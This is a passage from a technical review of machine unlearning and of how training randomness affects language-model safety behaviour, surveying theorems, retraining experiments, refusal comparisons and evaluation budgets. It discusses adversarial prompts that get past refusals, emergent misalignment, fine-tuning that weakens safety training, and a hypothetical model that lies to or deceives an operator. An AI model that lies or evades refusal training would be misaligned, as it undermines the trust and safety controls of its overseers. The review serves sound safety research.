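A smaller experiment is closer to that case. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded answers that complied. They trained on the three kinds of answer in all six possible orders, then unlearned one of the compliant wordings. In the two orders that began with that wording, the other compliant wording became unlikely too. In the other four, only the unlearned wording became unlikely. A developer who tested only the unlearned wording would have reported success in all six cases.

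### How far the theorem reaches

After 20 steps, the two models in the small example predict about 39 and 43 when the correct answer is 1, which no sensible retrained model would do. Gradient ascent on a squared error never converges, so even a single model would eventually move away from any fixed target. The theorem's guarantee holds only after enough steps, and developers avoid long runs of ascent, which ruin the model. For short runs, the evidence comes mainly from the experiments, in which the orderings diverged within a few steps.

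Stopping early doesn't remove the problem entirely. In a linear model, gradients from the forget set never change the weights in directions the set doesn't cover. Any difference between θ_AB and θ_BA in those directions remains however long the developer runs the method, so the two models can't both match one target exactly.

The theorem also assumes a single shared target, but a developer could retrain each model in its own order and compare it with its own reference. If the two references were also 0.1 apart, the initial gap of 0.1 would be no obstacle. After 20 steps, at least one model would still have to be about 1.9 from its reference, so separate targets help with short runs but not with long ones. In the language-model experiments a shared target is reasonable, because the three retained datasets always came in the same order. However, Yu and colleagues compared the orderings with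 each other, not with a retrained model.

Their definition also compares one treated model with one retrained model. Under a distributional definition, two treated models could differ as much as R1 and R6 do and both still be plausible results of retraining.

Yu and colleagues describe their result as an "impossibility triangle". When training has several stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: using only forget-set gradients, needing no knowledge of the training history, and matching retraining. They exclude from this result methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, and certified methods with stronger access to the data or model.

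### What the retain set adds

*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) shows that in linear regression, a single step of Newton's method reaches the retrained model exactly. The step uses the curvature of the loss on the retain set, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from its minimum.

For example, let the model be one number θ, fitted by least squares to the values 1, 1, 1 and 5. The best fit is their mean, 2, and retraining without the 5 gives 1. If the loss on a value y is ½(θ − y)², the gradient for the 5 at θ = 2 is 2 − 5 = −3. The retain loss, summed over the three 1s, has curvature 3. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives −1, and adding this to 2 gives 1, the same as retraining.

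Suppose the data had instead been −1 and 5. The trained model would again be 2 and the forget gradient again −3, but the curvature would be 1, so the same calculation would give −1, which is also correct. A local method would have the same inputs in both cases, so it could not determine whether to move the model to 1 or to −1.

A method can have the retain set and still fail by using it badly. A common approach minimises the retain loss minus some multiple of the forget loss. For the values 1, 1, 1 and 5, with a multiple of 1, the result is −1 instead of the correct 1. The method keeps pushing the model away from 5 after the 5's influence is gone, so the model ends up twice as far from the target as it was before treatment. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) reports a similar failure in logistic regression when the forget and retain sets are correlated.

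Tests on neural networks also suggest that certificates matter more than access to the retain set. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* describes an audit that measures how accurately someone can guess, from a treated model alone, which batches the developer had trained on and then unlearned. More accurate guesses imply a higher minimum value of ε. For certified methods, this minimum was very small, as their proofs imply. For uncertified methods, including fine-tuning on the retain set, it was often above 50, which is too high to give a useful guarantee.

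### Why forgetting can require a good memory

The example with two possible answers illustrates a more general problem. Yu and colleagues obtain different models from the same data, while *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) considers different datasets that produce the same model. The paper studies "forget-only" unlearning, in which the method receives only the trained model and the examples to forget.

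Their simplest case is a model that labels every point on a line at or above a threshold as positive. Training sets the threshold at the leftmost positive example, so a dataset with positive examples at 3, 5 and 9 and another with them at 3, 8 and 9 both give a threshold of 3. Retraining without the example at 3 moves the threshold to 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. A forget-only method receives the same model and the same request to forget 3 in both cases, so it must respond in the same way and can't be right for both.

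Choosing an answer at random doesn't help much. With N such datasets and N different targets, the method must divide its probability among the targets, so at least one gets a probability of 1/N or less. Radić and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on how far unlearning must be from retraining. They also require a method to leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to forget, because otherwise a method that always returned the same useless model would count as perfect.

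For some models, no finite limit on the error holds for every dataset and deletion request. A hard-margin support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible gap, and only the examples nearest the boundary determine the result. Two datasets can therefore produce the same machine, but deleting one example they share can make the retrained machines arbitrarily far apart.

Forget-only unlearning becomes possible if the model stores more information about its training data, and Radić and colleagues calculate how much more it needs. Suppose there are n examples among N possible positions on the line, and users may ask for up to m examples to be forgotten, where m is at most n/2. For the data distribution in their proof, an ordinary threshold contains log₂(N/n) bits of information about the data, and exact unlearning requires at least m times as much. If N/n is 1,024 and m is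 100, exact unlearning requires at least 1,000 bits instead of 10. A single threshold can't hold that much, so the developer would have to store something else alongside it.

Ridge regression can discard even more. Suppose each example belongs to a category and has a label of +1 or −1, and the model learns one number per category, equal to the sum of the category's labels divided by one more than its number of examples. A category with one label of each kind gets 0, and so does a category with two of each. If someone deletes a +1 from each category, retraining gives −1/2 for the first and −1/4 for the second. Both categories had the same value in the original model, so that model alone can't determine the new values.

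These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out success on a particular request. For example, deleting the example at 9 leaves the threshold at 3 for both datasets, so the model needs no change. A model that stored its whole training set could handle any request. Large neural networks memorise some of their training data, but Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use this. They have not calculated the bounds for such networks.

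The result matters most to someone who has a model's weights but not its training data, such as a company that downloads an open-weight model. The company can fine-tune the model and measure whether an unwanted behaviour has stopped. But it generally can't guarantee that the fine-tuned model matches one retrained with the behaviour's source documents left out. Even a copy of every source document may not be enough, because the retrained model may depend on the rest of the training data.

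### Matches that end when training resumes

A treated model that matches a retrained one may also stop matching it after further training. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that two models with identical outputs can diverge after one more gradient step if they compute those outputs from different internal features.

Suppose two models each multiply one feature of the input by a final weight. One has a feature of 1 and a weight of 2, and the other has a feature of 2 and a weight of 1, so both output 2. A training step changes the final weight in proportion to the feature. With a step size of 0.1 and a loss gradient of 1, the weights fall to 1.9 and 0.8, and the outputs fall to 1.9 and 1.6. A developer who compared only the original outputs would see no difference between the models.

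Dolgova and colleagues also prove that matching a retrained model can require a model to learn something new. They construct data in which an easy shortcut predicts the label everywhere, while a harder pattern predicts it correctly in the retain set and wrongly in the forget set. They scale the pattern so that its effects in the two sets cancel out, however small the forget set is. A model trained on all the data therefore relies on the shortcut and ignores the pattern, but a model retrained without the forget set learns to rely on the pattern.

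Two of the analysed unlearning methods never make this change. Both train the model on random labels for the forget set, and one also fine-tunes it on the retain set. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the shortcut remains about 50 times as strong as the feature the model should have learned. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

One experiment with real images tested eight methods for unlearning 20% of an image classifier's training data. Each model's features were then reused to recognise flowers. The retrained model's features gave 90.3% accuracy, and the treated models' gave between 75.5% and 89.7%. The original model also scored 89.7%, so a treated model could do well on this test by changing very little.

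## Experiments that retrain a model and compare its safety behaviour

If every run of a training recipe produced models that behaved alike, most of the rival definitions of removal would lead to the same conclusion, and a developer could use whichever was easiest to check. Researchers can't prove mathematically whether real language models behave this consistently, so they have to train several models with the same recipe and compare the results.

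### Early experiments with repeated training

D'Amour and colleagues retrained models to show that underspecification affects working systems. They trained one image classifier 50 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated copies, where mean accuracy was only 19.7%. They also pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did this about equally well, but the correlation between their gendered associations for occupations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other.

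In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times with different random seeds. The gender correlation in how the models interpret pronouns ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds. Giving each model extra training on text with male and female pronouns swapped at random lowered the average from 0.42 to 0.26, and most of the 25 models improved. Another 25 models pretrained on the swapped text averaged 0.19, but the gap between 0.26 and 0.19 could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The p-value would have been 0.005 if the researchers had accounted for variation between seeds but not for the test covering only 60 occupations. Claims that an intervention removed a behaviour are uncertain in the same two ways, because both the training runs and the test prompts are samples.

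In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of text-generating models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was stable across seeds, apart from two outlying runs. However, models trained from different seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These base models had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the study couldn't show how much safety behaviour varies.

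### A comparison of 150 models

Chang and colleagues filled this gap in October 2026. They started with 75 one-billion-parameter base models from DataDecide, a public collection that includes three training runs on each of 25 pretraining datasets. These models differ only in their pretraining data and seed. They gave every model the same post-training, which includes examples of refusing harmful requests, and did this twice with different seeds. Each of the 150 post-trained models answered 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times, and an automated judge marked every response as a refusal or not.

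This gives each model a profile, a list of its non-refusal rates, one per prompt. The researchers compared two models by correlating their profiles. A correlation near 1 means that prompts that often get past one model also often get past the other.

A rate from 20 responses is only an estimate, so even two copies of one model would have slightly different profiles and a correlation below 1. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues first estimated how reliable each profile is. They split a model's responses into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves, made a profile from each half, and took the correlation h between the two. The reliability of the profile from all 20 responses is then

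ρ = 2h / (1 + h).

For example, halves that correlate at 0.90 imply a reliability of about 0.95. If r is the measured correlation between models a and b, the corrected correlation is

r / √(ρ_a · ρ_b).

In one batch of twelve models, the reliabilities were all close to 0.945. Models from the same pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930. Dividing by 0.945 to correct for sampling noise raises this to 0.984, so most of their apparent disagreement was noise. For models from different runs on the same data, the same correction raises the correlation only from 0.767 to 0.811, so a large real difference remains.

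### Which prompts get past a model

The table gives the results for all 150 models. For the middle column, Chang and colleagues took the prompts that got past one model at least nine times in ten and counted how many got past the other model as often. For the last column, they took pairs of attack types whose success rates differed by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model and checked how often the order reversed on the other.

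| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model (%) | Leads that reverse on the other model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0 | 2.2 |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9 | 25.3 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7 | 26.6 |

Changing the pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. Changing the run lowers the correlation in all 25 recipes, by between 0.145 and 0.209.

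Some prompts are harder for every model, which raises all the correlations between models. Prompts in one large subset share components, so the researchers could estimate how much each component contributed to each model's rates and subtract it. After the subtraction, the gap in correlation grew from 0.210 to 0.525 between models from the same run and models that share only the data. Models from the same run therefore share more than a general weakness to certain components.

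The result doesn't seem to depend on the particular safety training. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with others from different public datasets, the gap was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same base models with the original examples. The judge is a bigger concern, because it often missed refusals. The average non-refusal rate was 53% by the judge's labels, and a correction based on human labels lowered it to about 28%. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one. The gap was 0.156 by their labels and 0.203 by the judge's on the same responses, both without the noise correction. The human figure is imprecise, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294, but it suggests the gap is real even though the judge's absolute rates are too high.

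Profiles differ enough between pretraining runs to identify which run a model came from. The researchers took the profile of a model with one post-training seed and looked for the closest match among 75 models with the other seed, one per pretraining run. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 random prompts. Identifying the pretraining data of an unfamiliar run was much harder, and they got 24 out of 50 right.

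Two models trained on the same data agree at about 0.81 on these prompts, so even a perfect unlearning method should agree with any one retrained reference only about that well. A lower score might mean that the method failed, or only that the reference came from an unusual run. A lightly fine-tuned model is also likely to resemble its untreated version more than any retrained model, whether or not the influence of the forget set is gone. A prompt-by-prompt comparison with one reference would therefore mostly measure which run each model came from.

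They also limit what a developer can carry over from one model to its successor. The developer of the invented assistant might find the prompts that most reliably make model A lie, train against them, and then use the same prompts to test next year's model. Some of the prompts would still be informative, but in Chang and colleagues' experiments, the most effective attack on one model was also the most effective on another run with the same data only 27% of the time, compared with 67% when only the post-training seed changed. They suggest that a new pretraining run may need its own adversarial testing.

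### How often prompts get past a model

Most removal claims report a behaviour rate averaged over prompts, so two models with the same rate can fail on very different prompts. Conversely, if one model's failure rate is 5 percentage points higher than another's on every prompt, their averages differ but the correlation between their per-prompt failure rates is 1.

Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in the 150 models' average rates to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. The data therefore had a large effect on how often prompts worked, although it had little effect on which prompts worked. These estimates are rough. The interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%, and the share depends on which datasets are compared. The 25 datasets in this comparison were general-purpose collections, and a developer who removed most text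 on a dangerous subject might see a larger effect.

Even so, chance accounts for about half the variation in the average, so comparing two recipes using one model from each can rank them wrongly. For every pair of recipes, Chang and colleagues checked whether two single models ranked in the same order as the recipes' six-model averages. The orders were reversed 23.4% of the time. This probably understates the problem a little, because each average includes the single model being compared.

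A single model's average rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points, about as much as the recipes' averages varied (a standard deviation of 3.5 points). Suppose filtering the pretraining data truly lowers the rate by 3.5 points, and a developer trains one model with the filter and one without. The standard error of the difference between them is 3.44 × √2, or about 4.9 points, so if the errors follow a normal curve, the filtered model will look worse about 24% of the time. With three pretraining runs on each side, the typical error in each recipe's average falls to 1.99 points, and the chance that the filtered models look worse on average falls to about 11%.

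Errors of this size would not overturn an effect of 20 points, so one model per recipe can be enough when the effect is large. The runs were also much more alike than the six invented models. Twelve models trained on the same data all had average rates between 46% and 51%, as scored by the judge. For a behaviour like this, the mean is a fair summary of what the recipe does. But all these models had the same safety training and still failed often, so they don't show whether a treatment that nearly eliminates a behaviour in some runs might leave it intact in others.

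### Repeating a run from its own seed

A developer who wants to know what model A would have been like without the source data might try to repeat A's pretraining from its own seed with those documents left out. Chang and colleagues' two reruns from an identical seed suggest that reusing the seed would make the new model only slightly more similar to A than using a different one. The original run and the two reruns had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for a shared run.

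The original run's different hardware and software don't explain the result, because the two reruns shared a set-up and still agreed with each other at only 0.851. In a shorter test, the researchers started three runs from identical weights and compared them after every step. Nearly all of the 99 blocks of weights already differed after the first step, by a few parts in a million overall. By the end of a full rerun, its weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed would be. Held-out loss, the usual measure of training progress, did not reveal the divergence, since the reruns' loss stayed close to that of the released runs throughout.

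Chang and colleagues also trained models that shared only the starting weights or only the data order with another run. Both kinds of pair agreed at 0.822, and pairs that shared neither agreed at 0.823. Sharing the whole seed raised agreement slightly, but even this small effect may not be general. On harmless prompts, which a good model shouldn't refuse, same-seed models agreed slightly less than models from different seeds (0.819 against 0.851).

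A seed therefore doesn't fully identify a pretraining run. If the developer repeated A's pretraining without the source data, the new model would differ from A partly because of the missing documents and partly because of rounding. Rounding alone would lower the correlation to about 0.84, so comparing the two models couldn't show how the documents affected A in particular. The rerun would be hardly a better stand-in for A's counterpart than R1 to R6, which used new seeds.

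Ilyas and Engstrom avoided this by making the arithmetic exactly repeatable. Developers who didn't do so from the start can't recover the missing model with another run, because they have no record of the order in which the chips added the numbers. The single-run counterfactual is still meaningful for such a model, but nobody can train the model it describes. In practice, a claim about what pretraining data did to an existing model usually has to rest on a comparison between groups of runs, which leaves uncertainty about any single run.

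Retraining gives much more consistent results for interventions made after pretraining. Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of twelve models, each from the same base model and with the same seed, and changed only how the software divided the work among the chips. The corrected correlation between the two versions was 0.9999, with an interval that includes 1, so they agreed as closely as one model tested twice. Their weights differed by about a quarter as much as they would with a new post-training seed. No refusal rate changed by more than 2.3 points across seven collections of prompts.

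So if the hypothetical developer's fine-tuning was part of post-training, the developer can closely approximate "the same run without the intervention" by taking the checkpoint from before the fine-tuning and running the remaining steps. The developer doesn't need to repeat the arithmetic exactly, because even a new post-training seed gives a correlation of 0.984. This is consistent with Kwok and colleagues' finding that small disturbances affect a pretrained network much less than a new one.

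### Fine-tuning the same model again

Later steps may be unpredictable even when profiles are highly correlated. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* examines how fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes weakens its safety training. The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on each of two general instruction datasets with no safety-related questions. They repeated every run with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Together with a control experiment, these runs produced 150 checkpoints. The harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

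For every combination of model and dataset, the retrained models were substantially more harmful than the original. Seeds affected the size of the increase, most of all in the case where five copies of the Llama model scored from 0.73 to 0.82. If each of 440 answers were an independent draw with a 78% chance of being harmful, a model's score would have a standard error of about 2 points, and the scores of five identical models would typically span 4 to 5 points. The observed range of 9 points is about twice that, but it is also the largest of many ranges in the study. The seeds probably did produce somewhat different models here, though the difference is smaller than the raw range suggests.

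Differences of this size can matter when the effect being measured is small. The Llama models were more harmful on average when the researchers sampled their answers with more randomness, but the ranges across seeds overlapped, so a researcher with only one fine-tuned model could have found the opposite.

The control experiment tested whether the damage came from fine-tuning itself or from the content of the data. The researchers kept the questions but replaced the human answers with ones the Llama model had written, then fine-tuned the model on those answers. Harmfulness rose far less, and with one of the datasets it fell at first. This works like a sham intervention, a control that copies the amount of training but uses neutral data. Because the researchers repeated the control with five seeds too, they had good grounds for attributing the damage to the content.

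There is also evidence that fine-tuning produces similar models even when the training process differs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in general. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice several times, using different schedules for raising and lowering the size of the training steps. They wanted to know whether any schedule would produce a model that learned the financial advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

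The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score. This difference was small, and it shrank as they tested the models on more questions, as it would if much of it were measurement noise. In most cases, how badly a model behaved depended on how far its training loss had fallen.

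Zhang and colleagues' result counts against the idea that every training procedure leaves safety behaviour undetermined, and it comes from a much larger model than Chang and colleagues used. But all the runs started from the same finished model, and Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They also varied the schedule for one dataset rather than the pretraining seed. Their result is compatible with Chang and colleagues' figure of 0.984 for models from one pretraining run, but it provides little evidence about the figure of 0.811 for models from different runs.

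### Models that match until the next round of training

Dolgova and colleagues proved that two models with identical outputs can diverge after one more training step. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, report something similar in language models with safety training. They took a one-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, after 49 billion tokens (word fragments), and made six branches from it. They trained each branch on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier amount, from a different source. Two branches used web text with different filters, and the others used mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about values and AI conduct, or safety text that criticises unsafe answers. All six then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusal training.

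By then the branches were within about a point of each other on refusal, following instructions and general ability. The researchers then trained every branch on pairs of better and worse answers chosen for helpfulness, which tends to weaken refusal as a side effect. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in one of the web-text branches and by 24.0 points in the safety-text branch. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task gave a similar result. Both branches learned the arithmetic about equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and by 6.1 points in the safety-text branch.

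The timing of the safety text also mattered. Lu and colleagues gave two further branches the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of about 21 points across three tests when the safety text came last, and by about 36 points when it came first.

This study varied the training data and repeated only post-training with different seeds. The results differed little across the three seeds, but part of the gap between two branches could still come from chance in the last stretch of pretraining, which the seeds didn't cover. The effect of the order and a similar result in a second family of models make it unlikely that chance explains the whole gap. The safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests, so it kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better sense of when to refuse.

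Two treated models can therefore pass the same tests for removal and still differ in how long the treatment lasts. In the invented example, A and D both have a behaviour rate of 1% after treatment. If the developer then trains them for helpfulness, the rate might rise again in one and stay low in the other. Yang and Park found the same kind of hidden difference between seeds in their toy networks. The safest check is to measure the behaviour again after every later stage of training.

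The effect depended on the size of the last stretch of training relative to everything before it. The benefit of the safety text was 9.1 points when the text equalled about 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and about 0.5 points at 0.0125%, its share after 4 trillion tokens. The 3.0-point figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds. If the benefit depends on this share, a developer who had already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of such text to reach 1%.

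### Model size

Leading AI systems are far larger than any model these researchers pretrained more than once. Chang and colleagues' largest models had one billion parameters. On their main dataset, the gap between models that shared a run and models that shared only the data was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. The gap may be starting to shrink as models grow, but three runs at each of three sizes, all on one dataset, are too few to extrapolate to models hundreds of times larger.

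Evidence from other fields doesn't settle whether starting from a shared checkpoint makes retrained models vary more or less, either. D'Amour and colleagues compared their 50 image classifiers with 30 copies of a larger one, all trained from the same pretrained checkpoint. The larger models varied less on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points compared with 2.4 for the smaller ones, but more on images with altered contrast, at 1.9 points compared with 0.8.

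Repeating the comparison with larger models would take a lot of compute. Rerunning the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model took about 745 GPU-hours. Chang and colleagues cite another group that pretrained ten seven-billion-parameter models, at about 15,000 GPU-hours each on older chips. Only the companies that train the largest systems could afford even one repetition at that scale. Post-training takes much less compute, so a company could repeat it several times from one base model to learn how much the results of that stage vary.

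These studies also test fairly simple behaviour. Most of the tests measure whether a model refuses a single request, which safety training addresses directly with many examples. A disposition to deceive an operator during a long task might vary more between runs, because training addresses it less directly, or it might vary less, if most runs never develop it.

Chang and colleagues also compared models only after safety training. Their base models may have differed in how readily they complied, and the same training may have changed some of them more than others. Researchers have to measure each model before and after an intervention to find out whether it works on one run and fails on another, as with A and C.

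## Experiments that repeat the intervention on different training runs

Most experiments that apply the same intervention to several trained models use small image classifiers or start from a finished language model, because repeating pretraining takes a lot of compute.

### The 2023 unlearning competition

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* describes a competition held in late 2023 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which 1,121 teams tried to find better unlearning methods. The organisers had trained a small network to guess people's age groups from photographs of their faces, and they imagined that some of these people had asked the developer to delete their pictures. The forget set contained every photograph of those people, about 2% of the training data. Each team wrote code to unlearn the forget set in at most about a fifth of the time retraining would take.

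The organisers scored forgetting by estimating ε from the (ε, δ) definition. For each photograph in the forget set, they recorded how confident 512 treated models and 512 retrained models were in the correct age group. They then searched for the cut-off, or pair of cut-offs, that best told the two groups apart. Let FPR be the share of treated models that this rule mistakes for retrained ones, and FNR the share of retrained models that it mistakes for treated ones. The estimate is

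ε̂ = the larger of ln[(1 − δ − FPR)/FNR] and ln[(1 − δ − FNR)/FPR].

Suppose δ is negligible. If the best rule for one photograph misclassifies 10% of each group, ε̂ is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the best rule for a second photograph misclassifies 40% of each group, ε̂ is ln 1.5, or about 0.4. The points for a photograph halved each time ε̂ reached another multiple of 0.5, so the second photograph would earn 16 times as many points as the first. The organisers averaged the points over the forget set, then reduced the score if the treated models were less accurate than the retrained ones.

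Scoring each photograph separately reveals failures that don't show up in an average. Several methods had forget-set accuracies about equally far from the retrained models' accuracy, but their forgetting scores were very different.

The scoring needed a lot of training, even in the competition's reduced form. The organisers produced 512 retrained models but only one original model, and ran each team's code on that original 512 times. For their later report they also used a full design, in which every treated model starts from its own original. With 1,024 models of each kind and 20 repetitions for error bars, this design requires 20,480 original models and as many retrained ones. The organisers acknowledge that unlearning would be pointless if checking it always took more compute than retraining. A developer could test a method thoroughly once and then reuse it, but only if the results carry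 over to new forget sets.

The reduced and full designs mostly ranked the leading methods in the same order. The exception was an entry called Fanchuan, which scored too low when every run started from the same original model. Fanchuan adds no random noise, so its 512 treated models were probably too alike to match the variety among the retrained models.

### Repeating only the unlearning step

Many researchers test unlearning methods on a single trained model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, show how this can mislead. They distinguish the training seed, which fixes the random choices made in training the original model, from the unlearning seed, which fixes those made during unlearning. Researchers usually use one training seed and three to ten unlearning seeds.

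Let σ²_train be the variance between original models in their average result after treatment, and σ²_unlearn the average variance between repeated treatments of the same model. The total variance σ² is the sum of the two. If a researcher trains I original models and treats each of them J times, the variance of the overall average is

(1/I)(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J).

The share of the total variance that comes from training is the intraclass correlation coefficient, ICC = σ²_train/σ². In terms of the ICC, the variance of the average is

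(σ²/I)(ICC + (1 − ICC)/J).

Suppose the total variance is 1 and the ICC is 0.5. Treating one original model 100 times gives a mean result with a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505. Treating ten original models once each reduces the variance to 0.1. Even treating two original models once each gives 0.5, slightly less than treating one model 100 times.

Repeating the treatment on one model helps so little because every treated copy shares whatever is unusual about that model. In the invented example, fine-tuning model A a hundred times would never reveal that the treatment fails on model C.

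The competition report used a single training seed for the competition itself but many original models in its later comparisons, so Lanyon and colleagues are only partly right that it relied on a single seed.

### How to divide a fixed budget

Training usually takes much more compute than unlearning, so it can be worth treating each original model more than once. Let c_train be the cost of training one model and c_unlearn the cost of treating and testing it once. The whole experiment costs I(c_train + J·c_unlearn). With a fixed budget, the number of models I is inversely proportional to the cost per model, so the variance of the average is proportional to

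(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J)(c_train + J·c_unlearn).

Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on J. One is J·σ²_train·c_unlearn, which grows with J, and the other is σ²_unlearn·c_train/J, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and solving for J gives

J = √[((1 − ICC)/ICC) × (c_train/c_unlearn)].

Lanyon and colleagues round this up to a whole number, then train as many models as the budget allows.

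For example, suppose training a model uses 50 units of the budget, a treatment uses 1 unit and the ICC is 0.5. The rule gives √50, or about 7.1, so each model should get eight treatments. A budget of 580 units covers ten models at 58 units each, and the variance is (0.5 + 0.5/8)/10, or about 0.056. With only one treatment per model, the same budget would cover 11 models and the variance would be 0.091. With a single model, it would cover 530 treatments and the variance would be 0.501.

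Researchers need fewer treatments per model when the ICC is higher. At an ICC of 0.9, the rule gives three, and a method with no randomness of its own needs only one. Researchers have to estimate the ICC first, which itself requires several training seeds.

### What 75 training seeds showed

Lanyon and colleagues trained a small image classifier from scratch with 75 seeds on each of two datasets, which contain the same photographs sorted into 100 narrow classes or 20 broad ones. They then tried to make the models forget either a whole class or one narrow class within a broad one. They tested five classes in each of three scenarios, with ten unlearning seeds per model, which gave 750 treated models for each method and class.

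The table covers attempts to make a model forget a whole class. The variances are for accuracy on test images of that class, in squared percentage points. All figures are averages over ten classes. The last column gives the number of training seeds needed for a 95% confidence interval 2 points wide.

| Method | Variance from training seeds | Variance from unlearning seeds | ICC | Training seeds needed |
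|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, corrected version | 455.2 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1,749 |
| UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 0.52 | 184 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.41 | 12 |
| Random Labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.09 | 1 |

Random Labels trains the original model on the forgotten images with wrong labels chosen at random. Bad Teacher trains it to imitate an incompetent model on those images. UNSIR damages the original model with artificial noise and then repairs it, and SSD shrinks selected weights.

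Estimating UNSIR's average result to within one point would take about 184 separately trained models. The number needed varied enormously between classes, and the formula used to calculate it becomes unreliable when accuracy is close to 0%. Still, one training seed, the usual number, is clearly too few for some of these methods.

Unlearning seeds sometimes contributed more variance than training seeds. When the models had to forget a narrow class within a broad one, Random Labels had a variance of 43.4 from unlearning seeds and 7.2 from training seeds. Researchers therefore can't assume they know the ICC for a new method, or for an old method put to a new use.

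Models retrained without the forgotten class typically varied less across training seeds than treated models did. A method can therefore match the retrained models' average and still fail to achieve distributional removal, because its results vary too much.

The language-model experiment was much smaller. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's invented authors with five seeds, then used each unlearning method once on each model to remove 1% of those authors. Some methods, including gradient ascent, produced results that spanned nearly the full range of both general ability and forget quality. With only one unlearning run per model, the experiment can't separate the effect of the training seed from that of the unlearning seed.

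Part of the spread in forget quality may also be an artefact of the score, which is a p-value. If a treated model matched its reference perfectly and the test's assumptions held, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Five such models could therefore get very different scores. This doesn't explain the spread in general ability.

Training in this experiment meant about ten minutes of fine-tuning on a finished model. The researchers point out that this makes it practical to use several training seeds. However, all five models shared one pretraining run, and Chang and colleagues found much larger differences between pretraining runs than between post-training seeds. Separately pretrained models might therefore respond to unlearning even less consistently.

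### Editing weights directly

Of the methods in these experiments, SSD and a variant called LFSSD come closest to a repeated weight edit, because they change selected weights directly instead of training the model further. For each weight, SSD squares the gradient of the loss on each example in a dataset and averages the results. A high average means the weight matters a lot for that data. If a weight matters sufficiently more for the forget set than for the retain set, SSD multiplies it by a factor below 1.

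None of this involves chance, so treating the same model twice should give the same result. In the original code, the result depended on which examples happened to share a batch, because the code averaged the gradients within each batch before squaring them. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3, the average of the squares is 9, but the square of the average is 0. After Lanyon and colleagues corrected the error, the methods gave identical results every time they treated the same model.

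Results differed between models. Corrected SSD's accuracy on the forgotten class had a variance of 455, or a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. A researcher who ran it 100 times on one model would see no variation and might wrongly conclude that the method was reliable. Some of the variation may be because Lanyon and colleagues didn't retune settings that suited the old code. The original SSD's accuracy was much steadier on the forgotten class (a variance of 0.1) but varied widely on the retained classes (a variance of 120).

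Corrected LFSSD's forget accuracy did not vary when it removed a whole class, but it had a standard deviation of 6 to 7 points when it removed a narrow class within a broad one. How consistently an edit works can therefore depend on what it is meant to remove.

These were small image classifiers. None of the experiments edits a single fact in several separately pretrained language models, so they provide little evidence about how consistently such an edit would work.

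### Fine-tuning with 602 runs

Consistency training teaches a language model to give similar answers to repeated or different versions of the same question. Developers like it because it needs few human labels. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested whether it also changes unwanted behaviour.

They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways:

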